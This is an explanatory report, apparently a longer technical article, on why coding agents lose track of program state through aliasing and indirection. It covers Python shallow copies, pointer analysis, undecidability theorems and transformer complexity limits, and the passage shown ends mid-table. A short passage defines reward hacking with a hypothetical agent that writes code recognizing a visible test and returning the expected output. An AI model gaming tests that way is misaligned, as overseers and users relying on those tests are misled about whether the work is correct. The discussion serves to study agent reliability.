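# State tracking under indirection as a reliability limit for autonomous coding agents

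## Program state, aliasing and coding agents

A coding agent is an AI language model that works on software with some independence, reading and editing files, running commands and trying again when something fails. To do this well, it has to keep track of what a program's data look like after each change, which researchers call state tracking. This gets harder when a program can reach the same data by more than one route, because a change made through one route then shows up on all the others. Compiler researchers call this aliasing and have studied it for decades, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents.

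### A list that two configurations share

Seven lines of Python can show the difficulty. They create two sets of settings for a network program from the same defaults, then customize one of the two sets.

```python
defaults = {"retries": 3, "hosts": []}   # line 1
a = defaults.copy()                      # line 2
b = defaults.copy()                      # line 3
a["hosts"].append("x")                   # line 4
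a["retries"] = 5                         # line 5
print(a)   # line 6: {'retries': 5, 'hosts': ['x']}
print(b)   # line 7: {'retries': 3, 'hosts': ['x']}
```

The program creates `b` on line 3 and prints it on line 7, and no line in between mentions it. Yet by line 7 `b` has gained a host, while its retry count is still 3.

Line 1 creates a dictionary, Python's table of keys and values, that maps "retries" to the number 3 and "hosts" to an empty list. The dictionary holds only references to these two objects, which are stored elsewhere in memory. *Objects, values and types*, a chapter of the Python language reference, calls any object that holds references to other objects a container.

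Lines 2 and 3 make shallow copies of the dictionary. According to the documentation of Python's *copy* module, a plain assignment such as `a = defaults` copies nothing and only binds another name to the existing object. The dictionary's `copy()` method creates a new dictionary, but fills it with references to the objects that the original already held. After line 3 the program therefore has three dictionaries and one list.

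On line 4, Python looks up that list through `a` and appends "x" to it. This is mutation, which changes the object itself, so the change is visible through every reference to it. Line 5 makes the "retries" key in `a`'s dictionary refer to 5 instead of 3. This is rebinding, and it affects only that key in that dictionary.

| Expression | Object and value after line 3 | Object and value after line 5 |
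|---|---|---|
| `defaults["retries"]` | the number 3 | the number 3 |
| `a["retries"]` | the number 3 | the number 5 (line 5 rebound the key) |
| `b["retries"]` | the number 3 | the number 3 |
| `defaults["hosts"]` | list L, `[]` | list L, `["x"]` |
| `a["hosts"]` | list L, `[]` | list L, `["x"]` (line 4 mutated L) |
| `b["hosts"]` | list L, `[]` | list L, `["x"]` |

A shallow copy shares numbers as well as lists, so both dictionaries refer to the same number 3. This does no harm, because Python numbers can't be changed in place. Strings behave the same way. In an example from *The Python Memory Model*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, a program adds a surname to the string "Diane". Python makes a new string object and points the variable at it, leaving the old object unchanged.

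Small differences in a program's text determine whether it changes a shared list or builds a new one. If line 4 had been `a["hosts"] = a["hosts"] + ["x"]`, Python would have built a new list and rebound `a`'s key to it, and `b` would have kept its empty list. The line `a["hosts"] += ["x"]` extends the shared list in place, even though it looks like shorthand for the same assignment.

The most natural test of this code makes one configuration, adds a host, sets the retries to 5 and compares the result with what it should be. The test passes because `a` is correct. Only code that makes two configurations goes wrong, and even then Python raises no exception. Both dictionaries have the right keys and types, but the program contacts a host that nobody gave to `b`. The defaults have changed as well, so every configuration made later in the same run starts with "x" in its list. A second test, which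 checks that a fresh configuration has no hosts, would pass if it ran before the first test and fail if it ran after it.

Replacing `copy()` with `deepcopy()`, which also copies the objects inside, fixes the example, but deep copies may copy too much, according to Python's documentation, including data that the copies should share. If "hosts" were a registry that all configurations were supposed to share, using `deepcopy()` would introduce a bug. The seven lines don't show whether the programmer intended the sharing, so a reader who notices it still has to find out.

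### State, indirection and aliases

Program state means the values that all variables and memory cells hold at one moment of a run. State tracking means working out the current state from a starting state and a sequence of changes. The state includes references as well as numbers. Someone who remembers every value after line 3 of the example has run but forgets which keys lead to which objects will get line 7 wrong.

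Indirection is reaching data or code through something that refers to it. Python's object references are a form of indirection that the source code does not show, while C programmers write it explicitly with pointers. A pointer is a variable whose value is a memory address. After the assignment `p = &a`, `*p` stands for whatever cell `p` points to, which is `a`. Soffia (2008), in *Definition and Implementation of a Points-To Analysis for C-like Languages*, adds a second level with `pp = &p`, after which `**pp` also reaches `a`.

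Programs can refer to code indirectly too. A function pointer holds the address of a function, so a call through it runs whichever function the program last stored there. A callback is a function that one part of a program passes to another to run later, by which time the data may have changed. Ordinary helper functions in other files have much the same effect. A line such as `normalize(config)` may or may not modify `config`, and a reader has to open the other file to find out.

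Aliasing occurs when two or more names or expressions refer to the same memory cell or object. In the Python example, `a["hosts"]`, `b["hosts"]` and `defaults["hosts"]` are aliases. Pointers and references can create aliases, but so can array indexing. Soffia points out that the array elements `a[i]` and `a[j]` are aliases whenever `i` and `j` hold the same number, so determining whether they are aliases can require reasoning about arithmetic. In a self-referential data structure, a single assignment can create infinitely many aliases. If the `next` field of a list element is set to point back to that element, following `next` any number of times leads to the same cell.

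Whether two expressions are aliases can depend on the run. In another of Soffia's examples, a program points `p` at `a` and then, if a random number is not zero, points it at `b`. `*p` is then an alias of `a` on some runs and of `b` on others. Two expressions must-alias if they refer to the same cell on every possible run, and may-alias if they do so on some possible run. A pointer's points-to set contains the memory objects it might refer to, in this case `a` and `b`.

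Compilers need this information constantly. The documentation of LLVM, an open-source compiler framework, lists "must", "may" and "no" alias as the traditional results of comparing two pointers. A tool also returns "may" when it cannot determine the answer. In the Python example, `a["hosts"]` and `b["hosts"]` must-alias after line 3. If line 3 made a deep copy only when the user turned on an option, they would only may-alias, and a test run with the option on would not expose the bug.

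The last term from compiler research is data flow, the movement of values from the places that produce them to the places that use them. Dataflow analysis computes, without running the program, which values or assignments can reach each point in it. In the example, the string "x" enters on line 4 and comes out on line 7. Line 4 contains the name `a` and line 7 contains `b`, so a programmer who searched the file for `b` to explain its new host would not find the line responsible. More generally, as Hind and Pioli (2000) point out in *Which Pointer Analysis Should I Use?*, inspecting a statement does not reveal which memory location it accesses through a pointer. That location depends on other statements, possibly far away in the program.

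### How a coding agent works

An agent consists of a language model and a harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the software around the model that provides its tools and manages the text it receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The harness carries out any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a final message. A single task can take hundreds of tool calls, and the main product is often the code that the agent has changed along the way.

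Anthropic divides the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the suite again.

This gives an agent an advantage over a model that has only the source code. Such a model has to do execution prediction, which means stating what a program will output or hold in memory from its source and input alone. An agent can run line 7 instead of predicting its result. To check whether two configurations share a list, it can print both in one step.

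An agent that tests a change in only one configuration and sees it pass has little reason to test others unless it already suspects that they behave differently. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives an example from actual agent runs, in which an internal merge routine passes the agent's own test while the live service the user complained about keeps its old behavior. Agents that can run code therefore still need to track state, because choosing a test that could fail requires some idea of which parts of the program a change might reach.

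The agent also has to track workspace state, which is the actual state of the files, processes and test results it works on, as opposed to what it last read about them. Program state exists in memory only while a program runs, whereas workspace state persists from one run to the next and includes the source code itself. The agent relies on the record of tool outputs in its prompt, and each output describes the workspace at the moment of that call. If the agent reads a settings file and a formatting tool or a colleague later rewrites it, the old text is still in the prompt. The agent may then treat its private copy as if it were still connected to the original file. This is the reverse of the mistake in the Python example, where a programmer took a shared list for a private one.

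Harnesses offer some help, such as the note Claude Code adds to the conversation when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. But a workspace also contains running servers and old test results. On a long task, the record may also outgrow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The harness then replaces the record with a shorter version, which Anthropic's guide warns can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

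Researchers have begun to study workspace state directly. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's run partway through a task and continues it twice from there, once undisturbed and once after a change that matters to the task. One of its 12 families of change is stale evidence, where an observation describes an earlier state of the workspace and the agent must get a current observation before editing anything or accepting the work as complete.

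An agent can lose track of its working directory without outside interference. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents working through a command line, describes an agent built on GPT-5 that had to build a website inside a code repository. At its second step, the agent issued a command to find the repository and move into it. The command had no effect and printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the directory was not a repository. This failure also involved indirection, because the agent stored the result of a search in a variable and moved to the directory it named, instead of typing the directory's name. In the shell, an empty search result would have become a dot, which stands for the current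 directory, and moving to the current directory produces no error message.

An agent with an accurate model of the program can still misjudge its own repair if its picture of the workspace is out of date. For example, an agent might repair the shallow copy correctly and then query a server that is still running the old code. It finds the stray host in `b`, concludes that the repair failed, and starts to change correct code.

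### What it would take to limit trust

A silent error is a wrong result that raises no exception, warning or failed test. The shallow copy is a clear example, but whether an error stays silent depends on the checks in place, and a test that creates two configurations would expose this one. In *InfraDev*, Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had agents reimplement changes to the software that trains and runs large AI models. They attribute many of the undetected state errors to tests that check what a single call returns and ignore the state it leaves behind.

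Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to check. For example, an agent could write code that recognizes the one-configuration test and returns the expected dictionary. That code would pass the visible test but fail held-out tests, which the agent never sees. An agent that makes a shallow copy by mistake can produce the same pattern of results.

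An overseer is a person, test suite, analysis tool or another model that checks an agent's work. In Claude Code, for example, the user can approve each edit and command, or let an automatic classifier review most actions and block the risky ones. The choice of overseer matters more as the volume of code grows, and *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents find bugs, describes agents as already producing code faster than people can review it.

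Losing track of state through indirection limits how far people can trust an agent's work only if four things are true. Models would have to do worse when a program adds aliases or layers of calls while the computation stays the same, because otherwise they might just be struggling with longer programs. The weakness would have to persist in agents that can run the code and see what it does. The resulting errors would have to get past the overseer, since a mistake that crashes the program wastes time but wouldn't mislead the overseer. And the errors would have to occur often enough in real work to matter.

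Any of these could fail. Models might do equally well on matched programs with and without aliases, or agents might routinely make the second configuration before declaring a task finished. Most failures in everyday use might also have some other cause, such as a misread request, in which case better state tracking would do little to make agents more trustworthy.

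## What static analysis can and cannot establish about aliases

Static analysis means working out what a program does, or could do, without running it. Optimizing compilers and many bug-finding tools rely on it. Møller and Schwartzbach write in *Static Program Analysis* that all interesting properties of program behavior are undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. Automated reasoning about software therefore generally has to approximate. For aliases, compiler researchers know a good deal about how accurate the approximations are, how much computation they require, and where exact answers become impossible.

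### Reaching definitions, and what a pointer does to them

A standard first exercise in dataflow analysis is to find which assignments could have produced a variable's value at a given point in a program. Compiler textbooks call an assignment a definition. A definition reaches a later point if some path leads there without passing another definition of the same variable.

The analysis treats each statement n as a node in a graph, with an arrow to every statement that might run next. Two equations describe each node:

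```
IN[n]  = union of OUT[m] over all predecessors m of n
OUT[n] = GEN[n] ∪ (IN[n] − KILL[n])
```

IN is the set of definitions that reach the statement, and OUT is the set that leaves it. GEN contains the definition that the statement makes, if any, and KILL contains all other definitions of the same variable, which the new one overwrites. In a loop, a statement can be its own indirect predecessor, so the equations are circular. The usual method starts with every set empty and recomputes until nothing changes. This terminates because the sets only grow and a program has finitely many definitions.

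For plain variables, GEN and KILL can be read straight off the text of a statement. That stops working as soon as the program writes through a pointer:

```c
int x = 1;         // line 1
int y = 1;         // line 2
int *p = &x;       // line 3
*p = 2;            // line 4
printf("%d", x);   // line 5
```

Line 4 does not contain the name `x`, so an analysis that tracks only names finds no definition of `x` there. It treats the definition on line 1 as still in effect at line 5 and concludes that the program prints 1, when it prints 2.

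To get this right, the analysis must determine where `p` points. If `p` must point to `x`, the analysis performs a strong update, which replaces the definition on line 1 with the one on line 4. If line 3 instead selects `&x` or `&y` depending on the user's input, line 4 may or may not define `x`, so the analysis has to perform a weak update, which adds the new definition without removing the old one.

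| What the analysis knows about `p` at line 4 | Definitions of `x` that reach line 5 | Conclusion about the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it ignores the pointer | line 1 | 1, which is wrong |
| `p` must point to `x` | line 4 | 2 |
| `p` may point to `x` or `y` | lines 1 and 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Nothing, and it assumes the worst | lines 1 and 4, with a similar doubt about every other variable in reach | 1 or 2 |

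Assuming that a pointer might refer to any visible object is safe, but it can make an analysis useless. Andersen (1994), in *Program Analysis and Specialization for the C Programming Language*, gives the example of live-variable analysis, which finds the variables whose current values the program may still need. Under that assumption, the analysis has to mark every visible object as live, which leaves a compiler little to optimize.

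A strong update is safe only if the points-to set has one member and that member stands for exactly one real cell. Programs can create any number of objects while they run, so an analysis has to group them, and it usually gives one name to all the objects that a given line of code creates. Møller and Schwartzbach give an example in which a function `mk` allocates a new cell containing null, and a program calls it twice, once for `a` and once for `b`. The analysis has one name for both cells. If the program then stores a non-null value through `b`, a strong update would record that the cell behind `a` has changed too, although it still contains null. Some analyses therefore count the cells each name stands for, which lets them use strong updates where the count is one.

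### Two ways to compute points-to sets

Andersen's thesis introduced the best-known method of finding out where pointers may point. It reduces all pointer operations in a program to four kinds of statement and derives a constraint from each. Writing pt(p) for the points-to set of `p`, the rules are:

| Rule | Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Address-of | `p = &x` | pt(p) includes x |
| Copy | `p = q` | pt(p) includes all of pt(q) |
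| Load | `p = *q` | for every cell c in pt(q), pt(p) includes all of pt(c) |
| Store | `*p = q` | for every cell c in pt(p), pt(c) includes all of pt(q) |

A solver fills in the address-of facts, then applies the other rules until no set grows. The store rule handles the hardest part of indirection, which is that a statement can change a variable without naming it. One of Andersen's examples runs `p = &x`, then `q = &p`, then `*q = &y`. The last statement changes `p`, and since pt(q) contains `p`, the store rule adds `y` to pt(p).

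The method ignores the order of statements, and its constraints run in one direction only. After `p = q`, whatever `q` may point to flows into `p`, but nothing flows back. Bjarne Steensgaard's method, which Steensgaard, in *Points-to Analysis in Almost Linear Time*, formulated as a kind of type inference, gives up that direction to gain speed. It treats an assignment as an equation, so that after `p = q` both pointers have the same set of targets. Four statements are enough to separate the methods:

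```c
p = &x;
q = &y;
r = p;
r = q;
```

Under Andersen's rules, the first two statements put `x` in pt(p) and `y` in pt(q). The two copies then put both in pt(r), and the solver is done. Steensgaard's rules give each pointer a single node for everything it may point to. The statement `r = p` makes `r` and `p` share a target node, which contains `x`. The statement `r = q` then makes `r` and `q` share a target node too, so the algorithm merges `x` and `y` into one node that all three pointers share.

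| Pointer | Where it points at the end of a real run | Andersen | Steensgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | x | {x} | {x, y} |
| `q` | y | {y} | {x, y} |
| `r` | y | {x, y} | {x, y} |

If the next statement is `*p = 2`, Andersen's result shows that only `x` can change. Steensgaard's result allows that `y` could change instead, and it also reports that `*p` and `*q` may be aliases, although they cannot be in any run of this program. The loss of precision can spread, because merging two cells also requires merging whatever they point to. *Fast and Accurate Flow-Insensitive Points-To Analysis*, by Shapiro and Horwitz, gives an example in which `a` may point to `b` or `d`, `b` points to `c`, and `d` points to `e`. Steensgaard's method merges `b` with `d` and therefore `c` with `e`, so it wrongly reports that `b` might point to `e`.

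The precision of Andersen's method increases its running time. In *Advanced Interprocedural Analysis*, Le Goues and Aldrich (2020) derive a worst-case time on the order of n³ for a program of size n, so doubling the program's size could multiply the time by eight. The program yields at most on the order of n constraints, and a load such as `p = *q` may have to be applied up to n² times, once for every combination of a cell that `q` may point to and a location that this cell may point to. In typical Java programs, few statements dereference any one variable, and the time grows roughly with n².

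Steensgaard's method processes each statement once. Each merge removes a node, so there can't be more merges than nodes, and the union-find data structure makes each merge take almost constant time. The total running time is therefore close to linear in the size of the program. In 1996 this was fast enough to analyze Microsoft Word, which had a million lines of code, about ten times as many as other pointer analyses could handle.

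Shapiro and Horwitz ran both methods on a collection of C programs. Andersen's was consistently more precise, and Steensgaard's average points-to set was often more than twice as large. The two took about the same time on small programs, but Andersen's could be far slower on larger ones. Their paper also proposes a compromise that sorts the variables into categories, merges cells only within a category, and repeats the analysis with different sortings. Because these methods err only by including too much, a pointer can't point to a target that is missing from even one result, so the final answer keeps only the targets that appear in all of them.

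### Flow, context and fields

Both methods are flow-insensitive, meaning they treat a program as an unordered collection of statements. Andersen's result for `r` above therefore still contains `x`, even though the last statement replaced it. A flow-sensitive analysis keeps a separate result for each point in the program, so it would report {x} after the third statement and {y} after the fourth.

Storing the results of a flow-sensitive analysis takes a lot of space. Andersen cites an earlier one by William Landi that produced more than two million aliases for a program of 3,000 lines. Andersen decided against flow-sensitivity partly for this reason, and partly because most C programs consist of many small functions, in which the order of statements matters less. The thesis describes a substitute that uses fewer resources. If a program sets `p` twice, an automatic tool can rename the two uses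 `p1` and `p2`, and a flow-insensitive analysis will then tell them apart. This fails when the program sets `p` through another pointer, as in `*q = &x`, because there is no `p` in the statement to rename.

A context-sensitive analysis distinguishes between different calls to the same function. Suppose a function returns the pointer it receives, and a program calls it once with `&x` and once with `&y`. A context-insensitive analysis merges the calls and reports that either result may point to either variable. A context-sensitive one reports the correct variable for each call, but it must analyze the function once per context. Merging loses the most precision for helper functions that many parts of a program use.

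Field-sensitivity concerns objects with several parts. A field-insensitive analysis keeps one points-to set for a whole object, while a field-sensitive one keeps a set for each field. The shared host list from the previous section shows the difference. If each call to `copy()` counts as creating its own dictionary, each key counts as a field, and L stands for the list, an Andersen-style analysis arrives at these sets:

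| Expression | Field-sensitive | Field-insensitive |
|---|---|---|
| `a["hosts"]` | {L} | {L, 3, 5} |
| `b["hosts"]` | {L} | {L, 3} |
| `a["retries"]` | {3, 5} | {L, 3, 5} |
| `b["retries"]` | {3} | {L, 3} |

The field-sensitive analysis finds the bug. It shows that both configurations hold the same list and that the new retry count of 5 stays in `a`. The old count of 3 remains in the set for `a["retries"]` only because the analysis ignores the order of statements. The field-insensitive analysis also detects the shared list, but it reports that every entry of `a` may be an alias of every entry of `b`, so a programmer would have no idea where to look. The field-sensitive analysis works this well only because the keys are fixed strings in the source code. If the program computed a key while running, the analysis could not determine which field it referred to.

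A sensible repair to that program would be to replace the shared defaults with a function that builds a new dictionary and a new list on every call. The two configurations would then share nothing. An analysis that names objects by the line that creates them would still report that the lists may be aliases, because the same line creates both. Møller and Schwartzbach describe a remedy called heap cloning, which adds the calling context to an object's name. The lists from the two calls then have different names, so the analysis no longer reports them as possible aliases.

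### What the undecidability theorems prove

Landi proved in 1992 that no amount of sensitivity, of any kind, can make an alias analysis exact for every program. *The undecidability of aliasing* (Ramalingam, 1994) gives simpler proofs of Landi's results. They apply to languages with if statements, loops, dynamic storage (creating new objects while the program runs) and recursive data structures (objects that can refer to others of their own kind, as in a linked list). Practically every general-purpose language in use has these features, including C, Java and Python.

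For these languages, the may-alias relation is not recursive, meaning that no algorithm can take any program and any two expressions and always finish with a correct answer about whether some run makes the two expressions refer to the same cell. A search through longer and longer runs would eventually find an alias if one existed, but might never end otherwise.

The must-alias relation is not even recursively enumerable, so no procedure can confirm every true must-alias claim, even if it is allowed to run forever on the false ones. A single run in which the two expressions refer to different cells refutes a claim, but a true claim must hold in every possible run, and there may be infinitely many.

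Landi's proof also holds when every path through the program can be executed. Undecidability in program analysis often comes from branches, because whether a program ever takes a certain branch can depend on an arbitrarily difficult calculation. Compiler researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the program could take any branch. Under that assumption, the equations for reaching definitions give exact answers for plain variables, but aliases remain undecidable because of indirection itself. Linked structures can grow without limit and so can store arbitrary data, which lets a programmer write code in which two pointers hold the same address on some path only if a certain puzzle has a solution.

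Landi also showed that the question is decidable but still PSPACE-complete for programs with no procedures and no dynamic storage, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Reps proved in *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis* that no analysis can be both fully context-sensitive and exact about data structures, because that problem is undecidable too.

Since no alias analysis can always be right, its designers have to choose which way it errs. A compiler that wrongly treats two pointers as separate may delete or reorder a write that the program needs, while one that wrongly treats them as possible aliases only misses an optimization. Compilers therefore use sound analyses, which over-approximate. The points-to sets these analyses produce may include targets that a pointer never has, but they never omit a real one. If two such sets have no member in common, the pointers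 are proved never to be aliases, but an overlap proves nothing because the shared target may be an artifact of the method. Designers of bug-finding tools can instead accept some missed aliases in return for fewer false alarms.

### How much a sound analysis leaves open in real C code

Most compilers work on one file at a time, which adds a practical difficulty to the theoretical one. A file calls functions defined elsewhere and receives pointers from them, but the analysis doesn't have the code for those functions. Andersen represented such pointers by a special location called Unknown. If a program assigned a value through an unknown pointer, the analysis stopped and reported the worst case, because the assignment might have changed any pointer in the program.

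*PIP* (Krogstie, Själander and colleagues, 2025) presents a less drastic way to remain sound. Its analysis tracks which memory locations escape from the file, meaning that code elsewhere could get their addresses. A pointer from outside can only refer to memory outside the file or to something that has escaped. In the paper's opening example, a file declares two variables, `x` and `y`, that other files can't access by name, and a pointer `p` that they can. Because `p` holds the address of `x`, outside code can reach `x`, and the analysis has to assume that any outside pointer might refer to it. The address of `y` never leaves the file, so the analysis can rule out outside pointers to `y`.

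An evaluation of an Andersen-style pointer analysis covered 3,659 C files from nine standard benchmark programs and four open-source ones, including the Emacs text editor. The analysis could not rule out external memory as a target for 51% of all pointers. The precision test checked whether each instruction that writes to memory could conflict with each of the other reads and writes in the same function. The baseline was BasicAA, a simpler analysis in LLVM that traces pointers back to their origins but does not follow them through function calls or other pointers. Adding the Andersen-style analysis to BasicAA reduced may-alias answers by 40% on average.

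These figures show that the analysis could not rule out half of all pointers leading out of the file, not that half of them do. The analysis was also flow-, context- and field-insensitive, so a more precise one might have ruled out more. But some of the uncertainty comes from the missing files, and even careful reading of a single file cannot remove it, so someone who reads one C file and states exactly what each pointer refers to is partly guessing about the rest of the program.

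Solving the analysis's constraints took 1.1 milliseconds per file on average. One file from Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF documents, took 41 seconds without the technique the paper is named after and less than 10 milliseconds with it, so the cubic worst case is a poor guide to how long a well-built solver takes in practice.

### From the theorems to AI agents

Aliasing is undecidable, but it doesn't follow that a language model can't reliably track aliases, or that a coding agent built on one will always make mistakes with shared data.

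One gap is that the theorems guarantee only that any fixed method fails on some program, not that it fails on programs people care about, or how often. If they ruled out useful alias tracking, they would rule it out for human programmers and compilers too, yet compilers routinely do useful work with pointers. Cuoq (2013), in *Of compiler warnings discussions*, gives this answer to people who doubt that sound analyzers are possible. The undecidability results are about Turing machines, whereas users of an analyzer aren't interested in arbitrary programs and will accept a few false alarms. The seven-line Python program with the shared list is easy to analyze, so Landi's undecidability result would not explain a model's failure on it.

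The theorems are also about all runs of a program. If the input is fixed and the program finishes, following it step by step shows whether two expressions are aliases at a given moment. That makes the question decidable for a single run, so errors in predicting a short one have to come from the model, not from the limits of computation. An agent can avoid these errors by having the program evaluate `a["hosts"] is b["hosts"]`, which in Python is true exactly when both expressions refer to the same object.

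An agent that runs a program and sees two expressions refer to the same cell has proved that they may alias, which an over-approximating static analysis cannot do. If it sees them refer to different cells, it has proved only that they are not must-aliases, since they might still alias on an input that takes another branch. Proving that they never alias requires an argument that covers every run, which a sound analysis can sometimes supply. In some cases, the analysis reports a possible alias but no run anyone has tried produces it. Landi's and Ramalingam's results imply that no combination of running and statically analyzing programs can resolve all such cases.

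A compiler has to work with the program it receives, but an agent that is writing or repairing code can often choose a version whose aliases are easy to determine, for example by building a new list for each configuration. The agent can also add a check that stops the program if two references unexpectedly point to the same object. Writing programs that are easy to analyze is often not hard in ordinary application code, and neither theorem applies to the difficulty of that task.

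No reader of code, whether a person, a compiler or a model, can be exact about aliases in general, and this limits what an agent can claim about its changes. An agent can be certain that the repaired program printed the right hosts, because that report describes one run. A passing test does not establish that the change can't affect any other configuration, since that claim covers every input and every caller. For a C file whose pointers come from elsewhere, the correct answer to whether a change could have other effects may well be "possibly", and an agent that always answers yes or no will sometimes claim more than anyone could know from the file.

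The distinction between strong and weak updates also precisely describes two mistakes a model could make when tracking a write through a pointer. It could keep only the old value, as if the write had not happened, or keep only the new one when the write might have gone somewhere else. A compiler avoids both mistakes by following a mechanical rule. The theorems do not establish whether a language model has learned anything equivalent, or how many changes it can track.

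## Theory of state tracking in language models

A compiler tracks state by applying a fixed rule to each statement. Language models have no such rule built in, so theorists have asked which sequences of state changes a given type of model could track with ideal training. Most of this work uses a simpler setting than programs with pointers, in which every variable has its own cell, there are no branches, and the text shows every change.

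### Five variables and a series of swaps

The standard hard case shuffles a few values among a few variables:

```python
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5   # line 1
a, b = b, a                     # line 2
b, c = c, b                     # line 3
a, d = d, a                     # line 4
d, e = e, d                     # line 5
a, c = c, a                     # line 6
```

| After line | a | b | c | d | e |
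|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Each swap is an update, a rule that turns any state into another state. Tracking the state means composing the updates into a single rearrangement with the same effect. The five swaps leave `a` unchanged and rotate the other four values by one place.

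The order of the updates matters. If lines 2 and 3 are swapped, the first three variables hold 3, 1 and 2 at that point instead of 2, 3 and 1. A mistake can also spread to other variables. Someone who overlooks line 2 gets the wrong values for `a` and `e`, although `e` does not appear in that line.

Five values can be rearranged in 120 ways, and the set of these permutations is called S5. The S5 word problem gives a sequence of permutations, called a word, and asks for their combined result. Any tracking task with a fixed, finite set of states can be converted into this one, which is why *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations as a model of state tracking in general. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) encodes each permutation as a series of chess moves, which shows that following a chess game from its list of moves is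 equally hard.

### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

Most large language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer can use what the layer below computed there and at earlier positions. One forward pass produces one token, a word or part of a word, so the number of layers limits the longest chain of dependent steps behind that token. A longer input adds computation within each layer but does not raise this limit, as He, Fan and colleagues point out in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026).

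Some problems have shortcuts that make this harmless. If a program only overwrites a variable, the variable's final value depends only on the last assignment. If a program flips a switch 1,000 times, it is enough to count the flips and check whether the total is even. For the swaps, neither the last line nor the number of lines gives the answer.

The best-known parallel method merges neighboring updates in pairs. Sixty-four rearrangements become 32, then 16, and so on until one is left after six rounds. Doubling the length of the sequence adds only one round, but the number of layers in a trained model is fixed.

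The two situations correspond to the complexity classes TC0 and NC1. TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can take any number of inputs and compute a majority vote, which lets them count. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that such a circuit can reproduce a transformer's forward pass if the transformer's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size, and the pairwise method fits that description. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives these definitions and notes Barrington's 1989 proof that S5 is complete for NC1, which means that every problem in NC1 can be converted into it.

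A transformer that solved S5 at every length in one pass would therefore mean that TC0 contains all of NC1. Theorists conjecture that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Recent AI-generated mathematics hasn't settled the question either. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, describes a November 2026 proof that separates two classes of algebraic computation, but notes that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

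Even if the conjecture is true, it only rules out a single network that works at every length. The pairwise method needs 16 rounds for 64,000 updates, and a model with dozens of layers might have enough layers to carry them out. The theory does not predict the length at which a particular model should fail, or whether a model would learn the pairwise method in training.

### Reasoning steps and their cost

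A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results. Every token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so a chain of written steps adds depth beyond what the layers provide. In the swap example, a model that writes all five values after each line only has to apply one swap to the most recent row.

He and colleagues tested this on A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which is as hard as S5 in the relevant sense. They trained small transformers, most with four layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote the running result after every rearrangement solved sequences of every length. When the experimenters erased these written steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. Models trained to write a fixed number of steps solved the task only if they wrote as many steps as the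 input had rearrangements. Models that wrote no steps succeeded on short sequences, and adding layers let them handle longer ones.

Large open-weight reasoning models, given the same problem in words, also fell to guessing-level accuracy without their written steps. A chain of limited length helped them less as the input grew. These results match a theorem in the paper, which holds for any transformer, however it was trained. If the steps are replaced with something that doesn't depend on their content, accuracy can't exceed what a constant-depth circuit achieves. For long inputs on A5, that is no better than guessing, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they were equal, a constant-depth circuit could solve the problem.

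Written reasoning removes the theoretical barrier, but its length leaves a practical one. Writing five values after each of 64,000 swaps would take 320,000 numbers, and any mistake would carry over into the rows below it. A model that got each step right 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, would get through all 64,000 steps without a mistake about once in 600 attempts.

### StateBench and its four levels

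S5 is an extreme case, and most assignments in ordinary programs are simpler. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), published in November, sorts tracking problems into four levels, each of which includes the ones above it in this table:

| Level | Name in algebra | Example | What the final value depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | r-trivial | `let x = 4` | the only assignment |
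| Overwrite | aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | the last assignment |
| Self-referential update | soluble | `x = x + 5` | the last plain assignment and every update since |
| Swap | general finite | `x, y = y, x` | possibly every swap, in order |

The levels come from a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that any system with finitely many states can be built as a cascade of simple parts, somewhat as whole numbers can be built from primes. A write-once problem needs only switches that can't be reset. An overwrite problem needs memory cells that a program can set repeatedly, and a self-referential problem also needs counters that wrap around after a prime number of steps. Swaps can require parts that don't break down into counters and whose operations give different results in a different order.

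"Aperiodic" means that for every update x there is a number n such that applying x n times has the same effect as applying it n + 1 times. For example, setting a variable to 4 twice has the same effect as setting it once. No such n exists for a swap, because each repetition undoes the one before.

The paper combines earlier theorems with new ones to show which architectures can solve each level at every length. It covers transformers and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that reads tokens in order and carries a fixed-size memory from one to the next.

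| Architecture | What it can express |
|---|---|
| Transformer with fixed numerical precision | write once |
| Transformer with extra precision inside its attention step | write once and some overwrite problems |
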